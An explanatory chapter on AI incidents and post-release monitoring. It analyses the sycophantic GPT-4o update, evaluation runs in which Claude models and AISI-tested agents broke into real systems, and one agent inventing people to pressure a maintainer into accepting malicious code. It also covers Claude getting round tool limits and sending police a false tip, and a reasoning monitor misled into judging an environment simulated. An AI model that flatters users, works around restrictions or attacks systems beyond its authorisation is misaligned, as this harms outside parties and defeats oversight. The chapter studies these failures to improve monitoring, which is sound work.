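On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, giving people the answers they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them had received the update and it had led one in a million to make a harmful decision, that would have been 500 people.

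OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before release. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them.

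The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but no release test measured it. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the release process. Managers released the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

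The checks relied on users' approval of a model as a sign that it was good for them. This is reasonable for most faults, such as wrong answers, because people dislike them, but people like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

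The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as training, so it had the same blind spot. The drug-dose assistant and its table of maximum doses had a similar problem when both used the same wrong weight. A bigger test would not have helped. If 55% of users prefer the flattering answers, the flattering version will win more than 99% of tests with 1,000 users and is practically certain to win a test with 100,000.

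OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault was easier to find quickly because it was visible in ordinary conversations. Two days of monitoring would probably miss a harm that builds up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on the model's approval.

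The design of the process failed, because no test would have measured sycophancy even if everyone had followed the process perfectly. The process also treated such behaviour as a matter of personality, which was not then a formal reason to block a release. This is a practical consequence of the dispute about which harms count as safety problems. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality, deception and similar issues as possible reasons to block a release.

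It is harder to judge whether the operation also failed. The testers' conversations were meant to catch problems that didn't show up in the numbers, and apparently they did. But "slightly off" is a weak warning, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they had similar doubts about most updates, overruling them again was an ordinary decision and seems reckless only in hindsight.

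The first account gave the company's focus on short-term feedback as the cause and left out the testers' doubts and the missing test. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a technical outage. An investigator with only the first account could have answered only three of the six questions.

### Security tests that reached real systems

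Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can attack computer systems. In one common test, the model has to break into a machine in a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The model runs without the filters that block such attacks in public products, because the filters would hide what it can do. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic wrote that this practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

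The main safeguard was therefore isolation from the internet. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, left some machines connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic had also assumed isolation when it wrote Claude's instructions. It told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false on the connected machines, and did not say which systems Claude could attack.

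In September, Anthropic published a fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had found four incidents, involving four models and seven runs of between about 10 and 34 hours each:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
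- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of live data.
- An internal research model broke into the systems of a company that had nothing to do with the test, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

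Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its test runs, and by the next day it had found the first three incidents. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. The repository's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, which limited the damage.

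The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search had missed a set of records from machines with internet access. Staff found the records while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator that has since agreed to investigate.

Occasional spot checks would probably not have found the incidents sooner. The first three involved six runs out of 141,006. Even a reviewer who read 10,000 of those runs at random would have had a 64% chance of missing all six. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

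Finding all four known incidents is only limited reassurance, because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Claude may also miss misconduct by Claude if both make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

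### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said instead that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

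The change came mainly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because of an honest mistake about its surroundings, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding run, were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system.

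Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model had been the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. But it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its stopping in July may have been luck.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as planned. If so, closing the open connection would be enough to prevent such incidents in these tests. The models' behaviour matters more in products whose users need them to have internet access. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. It also says the filters on its public model Claude Fable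 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

Anthropic also admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning. It had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. In a new test of that type, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their 30% rate may be weak evidence of what they would do to a real target.

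### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters.

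AISI ran seven models on a security challenge, 122 times in total. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

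The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within about an hour. Detection took up to three days, compared with three to seven months at Anthropic. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. Its general network security monitoring revealed the problem, but only after the agents had acted.

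The designers had assumed that a model with internet access would use it to download tools, and that its alignment training would keep it from attacking strangers. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by permitted means. That mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

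The mistaken instructions were an operational error. The more important failure was in the design, because the access and the disabled filters were both intentional and nothing else limited whom an agent could contact. The design may have been adequate when AISI adopted it. Only the models had changed since then, so reviewing the test setup alone would have revealed nothing new.

### Unintended actions on real websites

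Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes a milder and more varied set of cases. Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form, obtained restricted data, and bypassed limits on its web-page reading tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins during security tests.

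In the best-documented case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

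The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates the notification to 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. The delay did no known damage because the tip had gone to the spam folder. If it had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone corrected it.

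Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The safeguards depended on the model stopping instead. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic also relied on the model to decide which actions were harmless on pages that no person had chosen. If one web page in 10,000 has a form that can start a police inquiry, a medical referral or something equally serious, a model that carries out tasks on 100,000 random pages will come across about ten such forms.

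According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the permitted targets, actions and network limits more clearly. But users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automatic filters. It has temporarily switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations, which suggests that it regards the access itself as part of the problem.

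The forum also points out that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose in everyday work, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In September, Anthropic had taken comfort from the fact that its models were following instructions to attack, but these cases make that less reassuring. Severe behaviour may well occur only in such tests, but models evidently get round obstacles in ordinary work too. Operators whose agents have access to real websites should expect them to do this sometimes.

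### What counts of incidents leave out

A few cases at well-known organisations can't show whether failures are becoming more common. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%.

These figures are counts, and calculating a rate also requires a measure of how much people used AI. If use didn't change between the two years, incidents per use rose by 55%, but if use doubled, the rate fell by 22%. HaystackID, a legal technology company, cites figures from the same AI Index that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of surveyed firms use AI. These percentages don't measure how much more people used AI in 2025 than in 2024, because someone who went from asking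 one question a month to running an agent all day still counts as one user.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on who counts them. Stanford HAI explains that human editors review each submission to the database, which improves quality but favours prominent cases and English-language media. The totals for past years can change as the editors add cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

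People also disagree about what counts as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry covering break-ins at three organisations, while Anthropic counted the same events as three incidents in six runs. AISI describes its 19 actions as one incident. The GPT-4o update would also count as one, however many people it affected.

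In the AI Index's survey of businesses, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both years. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures don't show whether incidents per use rose, because the same companies may have been using AI much more.

Organisations that keep complete records can calculate a proper failure rate for their own systems, but it applies only to the conditions they assessed. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and in nine of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 alone. The figure in Anthropic's first review was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's overall rate is roughly 1,900 times higher, mainly because all of its runs had open internet access and a difficult security challenge, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained access. Neither figure can be used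 to predict how often a customer service agent will misbehave.

### Who wrote the accounts

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the organisations responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish, and AISI was investigating its own test. News reports add little independent evidence. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, attributes the explanation of the open connection to Anthropic. The Philadelphia police are an exception, because they checked their own records and confirmed what had happened to the tip.

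Both companies' first accounts left out or misjudged something important, and both companies later made corrections that made them look worse. OpenAI added within days that it had overruled testers, and Anthropic withdrew its more favourable view of its models after six weeks. These corrections are some evidence of honesty, since neither company had to make them. They are also a reason not to settle on a diagnosis from the first account, which a company usually writes before it has finished investigating.

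The sample is also biased toward developers that look for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it searched for them after a competitor's disclosure. A developer that never searches its records will have no incidents to report and may appear safer than one that searches thoroughly.

### Were the designs simply inadequate?

A blunter reading of all four cases is that the organisations connected powerful agents to the internet without adequate limits, or released a model without testing for an obvious fault. On this reading, decades-old security practice would have been enough, and elaborate theories about failures of oversight only make the failures sound more excusable. McKerchar's article for the security firm Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, leans towards this view. McKerchar had already described OpenAI's escape as mainly a failure of containment, and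 drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure.

This reading fits AISI's test and the GPT-4o update well, because in both the hazard would have been uncontrolled even if people had followed the plan exactly. It probably fits the Philadelphia case too, although there is little public evidence about Anthropic's other safeguards there beyond the fact that none of them stopped the form.

It fits Anthropic's security tests less well. The plan was to isolate the machines, and doing so would have prevented the break-ins, so the operation failed by the test in the sixth question. But the design depended heavily on one assumption and included no effective way to discover that it was false. Anthropic itself lists the missing checks: testing every possible path to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during each run, and reviewing them more thoroughly afterwards. The design was therefore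 sound in the narrow sense but not good. The early Opus 4.6 run suggests another gap, since a model that could not abandon an impossible task went on to attack somebody else.

Operators also learn too little about what to repair when every design is called inadequate. Anthropic's plan already called for isolation, so a stricter isolation rule alone would have achieved almost nothing. Anthropic needed someone to test the connection. AISI did need a new design, but that design will become outdated in the same way unless somebody reviews it whenever more capable models arrive. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and a way to act on testers' doubts about problems that nobody can measure yet.

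In three of the cases, an outsider's safeguard limited the harm. The software repository removed the malicious package, the project maintainer rejected the code, and the police website marked the tip as spam. Neither Anthropic nor AISI could have counted on this in advance. An operator should leave such protection out of the safety case unless the outsider has agreed to provide it.

| | GPT-4o update | Anthropic's security tests | AISI's security test | Claude on real websites |
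|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Public deployment | Testing before release | Testing by a government body | Tests and internal use |
| Safeguard | Automated tests, expert testers, safety tests and an A/B test | Isolation from the internet | Separation from AISI's other systems; the models' training | The models' training; limits on tools and sites |
| Assumption | Users' approval shows that a model is good for them | The machines have no internet connection | Agents will use the internet only for the task | A model that cannot finish a permitted task will stop |
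| What happened | The model flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses | Four models broke into real systems in seven runs | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs | Claude got round restrictions and sent the police a false tip |
| Detection time | About three days | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents; seven for the fourth | Up to three days | Up to 81 days for the false tip |
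| Who noticed | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's security staff | Anthropic; the police learned from the company |
| Design or operation | Design; perhaps also operation | Operation, in a design with too few checks | Mostly design, which had become outdated | Probably design |

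## Monitoring a deployed system and controlling its updates

In the cases above, people took between a few days and seven months to notice harmful behaviour. An operator can shorten this delay by deciding before release what to measure, and can limit the harm from a bad update by controlling how it reaches users.

### What can change after release

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sorts changes to an AI system into four layers: the model, the rest of the system (such as its tools, data sources and instructions), the safeguards, and the organisation that oversees it. These are changes that somebody makes to the system. Users and attackers can also change what they do, with effects on safety that may be just as large. The online retailer would need a different signal for each kind of change to its customer agent:

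| What changes | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the model but keeps its name | Different answers to a fixed set of questions, asked every night |
| Instructions (prompts) | Marketing staff tell the agent to sound more reassuring | A log of every edit, with test answers from before and after |
| Tools | The agent gains the power to arrange repairs | The number of times it uses each tool |
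| Data | The warehouse changes the format of its product codes | The share of lookups that find no match |
| Users | A big recall brings in worried customers | The share of conversations on each topic |
| Attackers | Somebody publishes a trick for getting round the filter | Bursts of nearly identical messages |
| Safeguards | An engineer loosens the filter to reduce complaints | The share of known bad messages that the filter blocks each day |
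| Human reviewers | Tired staff start to skim | The share of deliberately planted mistakes that they find |

The nightly questions would show that the vendor had replaced the model, but not that customers had started asking about something else.

Many of these changes are sudden. Others are drift, in which the system, its use or the organisation around it gradually moves away from the assessed conditions. Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems often use "drift" more narrowly, to mean a change in the data a model receives. Ferrario and Hatherley describe how these engineers look for it by comparing recent inputs with a reference set, often the training data, and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Fixed thresholds often work badly where conditions keep changing, so researchers are developing thresholds that adapt to recent variation.

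Adaptive thresholds could hide a slow decline in safety. Suppose the agent's rate of harmful replies grows by 5% a month. Comparing each month with the previous one would show a change small enough to dismiss as chance, but after a year the rate would have risen by 80%. The retailer should also compare the current rate with the one it accepted at release.

### An indicator for every assumption

The retailer's safety case depends on several assumptions, including that every message passes through the recall filter. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking their safety cases using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600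 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain that the measurement must come from observation, not theory, and that it doesn't count as an indicator without both the threshold and the claim. For example, whether it is acceptable for a car's camera to miss 1% of objects depends on what the car's other sensors will catch. The smoothness of a car's ride and the retailer's customer satisfaction score aren't safety indicators unless a safety claim depends on them.

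When a measurement crosses its threshold, the corresponding claim is false and the safety case needs repair, even if nobody has been hurt. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator looks normal, and that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to monitor them all.

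An indicator differs from a guard, which intervenes on the spot. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. A car that comes closer hasn't hit anyone, but something isn't working as its designers intended. If one car does this often, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault. Some problems are visible only across a fleet. Koopman and Kane note that if a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident proves little, so engineers have to check whether it is part of a trend.

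The threshold should be based on the claim, not on the system's usual performance. The retailer ran 10,000 tests on recalled products without a mistake, which supports a limit of 3 mistakes in 10,000 such conversations. Even without the filter, this limit keeps the retailer within its target of one mistake in a million conversations overall, as long as no more than one conversation in 300 concerns a recalled product. The share was one in 500 at release, so an alarm at one in 400 would give the retailer some time to act before the claim fails.

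The retailer could treat all the assumptions in its safety case this way:

| Assumption | Indicator | Alarm | Owner | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message passes through the filter | Messages sent with no record from the filter | 1 | Engineer on duty | Stop the agent from sending messages |
| The recall list is up to date | Age of the oldest recall notice not yet on the list | 4 hours | Recall manager | Withhold answers about that type of product |
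| The vendor leaves the model alone | Changed answers to 500 fixed questions | 15 in a night | Head of the agent team | Treat the model as a new version |
| Customers ask what they asked last month | Share of conversations about recalled products | 1 in 400 | Product safety manager | Send these customers to human staff |
| Reviewers recognise every mistake | Share of 200 planted mistakes found in a month | Below 95% | Head of review | Have other staff reread the sample |
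| The 900 test messages resemble the agent's real mistakes | Mistakes in the reviewers' sample that got past the filter | 2 in 30 days | Filter engineer | Write new tests based on the real mistakes |

The alarm for the filter follows from the safety case, even though it looks strict. If staff review 5,000 random conversations a day and the agent makes 3 mistakes in 10,000, they will find about 45 mistakes in 30 days. A filter that misses one in 300 should let through an average of 0.15 of those, so the chance that it lets through two or more is about 1%.

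Each indicator needs a named owner, because an alarm that goes to a whole department may go unanswered. The retailer should also agree on the response before release. Once the agent is earning money, the owner will be under the same pressure that cut the review board's time from ten days to three.

Fires and injuries also belong on the list, but they are lagging indicators, which reveal a problem only after harm has happened. The share of planted mistakes that reviewers find is a leading indicator, which can give a warning beforehand. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone and strongly recommends comparing the two kinds over time. If injuries double while every leading indicator stays normal, the retailer is measuring the wrong things.

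Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One sign of trouble is a loss that came without warning from any indicator. Another is an indicator that crosses its threshold again before staff have finished analysing the previous crossing, which means they can't keep up. This is early work that they have not yet tested in practice.

### How long a random sample takes to reveal a change

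Software can count messages that skipped the filter, but people have to read conversations to recognise many other harms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a reply that could hurt a customer, such as unsafe repair advice, and a change to the agent raises this to two. If staff review 5,000 random conversations a day, over 30 days they should find 15 such replies at the old rate and 30 at the new one.

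The actual count will vary by chance, approximately following the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the retailer sets its alarm at 23, the new rate will trigger it in about 92% of 30-day periods. The old rate will also trigger it in about 3% of them, or about once every two and a half years.

This alarm is good by statistical standards, but it is slow. At a million conversations a day, the doubled rate adds 100 harmful replies daily, or about 3,000 by the end of the 30 days. If the rate doubles halfway through a counting period, the expected count for that period is only 22.5, and the chance of an alarm at the end is about 50%.

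Counting over a shorter period gives an earlier but much less dependable alarm, unless the change is large:

| Harmful replies per 10,000 | Counting period | Alarm at | Chance of catching the change | Chance of a false alarm in each period | Extra harmful replies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rises to 2 | 7 days | 8 | 40% | 3% | 700 |
| 1 rises to 2 | 30 days | 23 | 92% | 3% | 3,000 |
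| 1 rises to 10 | 2 days | 4 | 99% | 2% | 1,800 |

The retailer could use several of these alarms together, with a short one to catch disasters and a long one to catch slow declines, but each adds false alarms.

All these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful reply. If the rate of harmful replies doubles just as the reviewers tire and start to miss half of them, they will still find about 15 in 30 days, and the retailer will think that nothing has changed. Of the signals in the earlier table, only the planted mistakes would reveal this.

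### Faster methods and their blind spots

The simplest way to speed up detection is to review more conversations. Ten times as many reviewers would gather the same evidence in three days, but the retailer can do nearly as well by reviewing the conversations most likely to contain harmful replies. Suppose 80% of harmful replies occur in the 5% of conversations that mention injuries, heat, smoke, medicines or children. If staff draw the 5,000 conversations they review each day from this group, they should find eight harmful replies a day at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the retailer counts harmful replies over two days and raises an alarm at 29, it would have about as few false alarms a year as before. It would catch the doubling within four days about 92% of the time, and by then the system would have given about 400 extra harmful replies.

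This targeted sample works only if the retailer knows where the harm will occur. If the agent starts giving dangerous advice about garden chemicals in conversations that contain none of the chosen words, the count won't change. Staff should therefore keep reading some random conversations. But if they read only 1,000 of those a day, they will need 150 days to gather as much evidence as they got in 30 days by reading 5,000 a day.

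An automated classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, can check every conversation. Suppose it flags 90% of those with harmful replies and one in 1,000 harmless ones. At the old rate, it will flag about 1,090 conversations a day, of which 90 are harmful. After the doubling, it will flag 180 harmful ones a day. Staff who read every flagged conversation should notice the increase within a day, while reading about a fifth as many conversations as before.

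The classifier may detect only the kinds of harm that its builders anticipated, and it may share the agent's blind spots. Reviewers can check for this using the random sample. If they find 15 harmful replies, the classifier should have flagged 13 or 14 of them. If it flagged only eight, it is missing something, and the retailer's daily figures are too low.

User reports can reveal a kind of harm that nobody at the retailer thought of, but people can't report what they don't notice. A customer who hears that a dangerous charger is safe goes away satisfied, just as many ChatGPT users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Reports are also noisy. If one harmful reply in 50 leads to a complaint, the doubling raises these complaints from two a day to four. The retailer receives 500 complaints a day on all subjects, and that total varies by about 20 from day to day through chance alone, so nobody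 will notice two more unless staff sort the complaints by subject.

### Three faults that routine checks missed

Anthropic had automated tests, staged releases and user reports in August 2025, and still took weeks to find out why some of Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

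| Fault | Effect | Dates | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to three models |
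| New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler fault | The likeliest word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Late August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September | Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models |

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. The routing fault was small until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much more common. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change.

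Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that these tests failed to detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 80% of those sent to the wrong server. On a 1,000-question test with 0.8% of questions misdirected, its score would fall by 0.08 percentage points, while chance alone moves it by about one point between tests. Even with 16% misdirected, the fall would be only 1.6 points. Scoring each type of server separately would show a ten-point fall, too large to attribute to chance.

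According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to link the data from each indicator to the configuration that produced it. An operator who records the server, model version, instructions and filter version for every reply can check each of these four separately for faults.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began.

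An earlier workaround had been hiding the compiler fault. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after finding that the system occasionally dropped the most likely word. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper fault. An old patch can be a safeguard that nobody has listed, so engineers should treat removing one as a change to the safeguards.

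Anthropic described poor answers and reported no injuries, but a routing fault could just as easily send requests to servers with an outdated safety filter. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems serving real users. The incident also supports keeping more than one method of detection, because users' complaints, though hard to interpret, prompted the investigation when the automated tests had not.

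### Releasing an update

The safety case helps an operator choose which tests to repeat after a change. The retailer should ask which claims the change could make false, and gather new evidence for those. Even a one-sentence edit telling the agent to sound more reassuring could affect the claim about false reassurance, so it needs new tests on recalled products. After a change to the filter, the retailer should rerun the 900 test messages, but probably not the tests of the agent alone. A new model from the vendor affects nearly everything. UL 4600 also requires developers to consider whether an update makes the indicators out of date.

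Tests before release will miss some faults, so the operator should give the new version to a few users first. Suppose the retailer sends 1% of its customers, or 10,000 conversations a day, to a version that doubles the rate of harmful replies. Staff review 5,000 of those conversations a day. After 30 days they have read 150,000, as many as in the earlier example, and an alarm set at 23 harmful replies still has a 92% chance of catching the doubling. But only about 30 extra harmful replies have occurred, instead of the 3,000 expected if every customer had received the new version.

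The retailer releases 20 versions a year, or one every 18 days, so it can't hold each one at 1% for a month. If the classifier checks all 10,000 conversations a day and staff read the ten or eleven it flags, the retailer will have about the same evidence in 17 days. Otherwise it has to release fewer versions or accept weaker evidence about each.

The retailer should choose the 1% at random and compare them with customers who use the old version over the same days. If it compared this month's new version with last month's old one, a recall in between could make the new version look dangerous. If it asked for volunteers, it would probably get customers who are unusually good with software. Even a fair comparison can miss harm that develops over months, or faults that depend on scale. Anthropic tries changes on small groups first, but its routing fault became serious only when the company redistributed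 work among its servers.

Rollback means returning to the previous version, and it is easy only if the operator has prepared for it. The retailer needs to keep the old model along with the instructions, tools and filter that worked with it, and to check regularly that this combination can still read current data. If the vendor withdraws old models, the retailer may have nothing to return to, so it should ask about this before signing the contract. The retailer also has to know which change to reverse. When several changes go live in the same week, as at Anthropic in late August, a dated log of all of them helps a lot, but releasing them one at a time is better.

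### When an updated system counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Schnurr explains that the modified system then counts as new, and that anyone other than the provider who makes such a change, including a customer, takes on the provider's legal duties. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

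According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), these rules will start to apply to high-risk systems on 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 in products that already have their own safety laws.

Schnurr describes a company that buys a system for ranking applicants for junior shop jobs. If it starts using the system to decide which employees to promote, and adds analysis of video recordings, this is likely to be a substantial modification. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

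- The company uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different groups.
- It lowers the score that an applicant needs, using a setting that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate.

In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such cases. Schnurr suggests including lists of examples on both sides of the line, as European guidance on medical devices does. When a change calls for a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

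The definition excludes changes that the original assessment foresaw, so a provider can avoid later assessments by planning for a wide range of changes at the start. This is reasonable if the provider's testing also covers that range. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, documented and had assessed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists its three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make; the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them; and an assessment of their effects. The FDA authorises the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, according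 to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The FDA issued this guidance in December 2024, and the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates a newer version to 18 August 2025.

A plan for the drug-dose assistant might allow its vendor to retrain it every three months on new records from adult patients, provided that errors don't rise by more than one percentage point in any group. Extending the assistant to children would still need a new application. How reliably the vendor can apply the one-point limit depends on the size of the test. If the test includes only 200 patients with weak kidneys and the usual error rate is 5%, chance alone will move the measured rate by about 1.5 points. The vendor could easily pass an update that was a point worse for these patients, or reject one that was no worse. A regulator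 who approves such a plan should ask for the number of patients in each group as well as the limit.

Even a careful change plan covers only one product. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them on the ward afterwards. To reduce the number of alarms, the ward system raises them earlier for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones. The vendor of the risk score then improves its accuracy for elderly patients, as its change plan allows. The ward system has not changed, but it may perform worse because the scores it receives now mean something slightly different.

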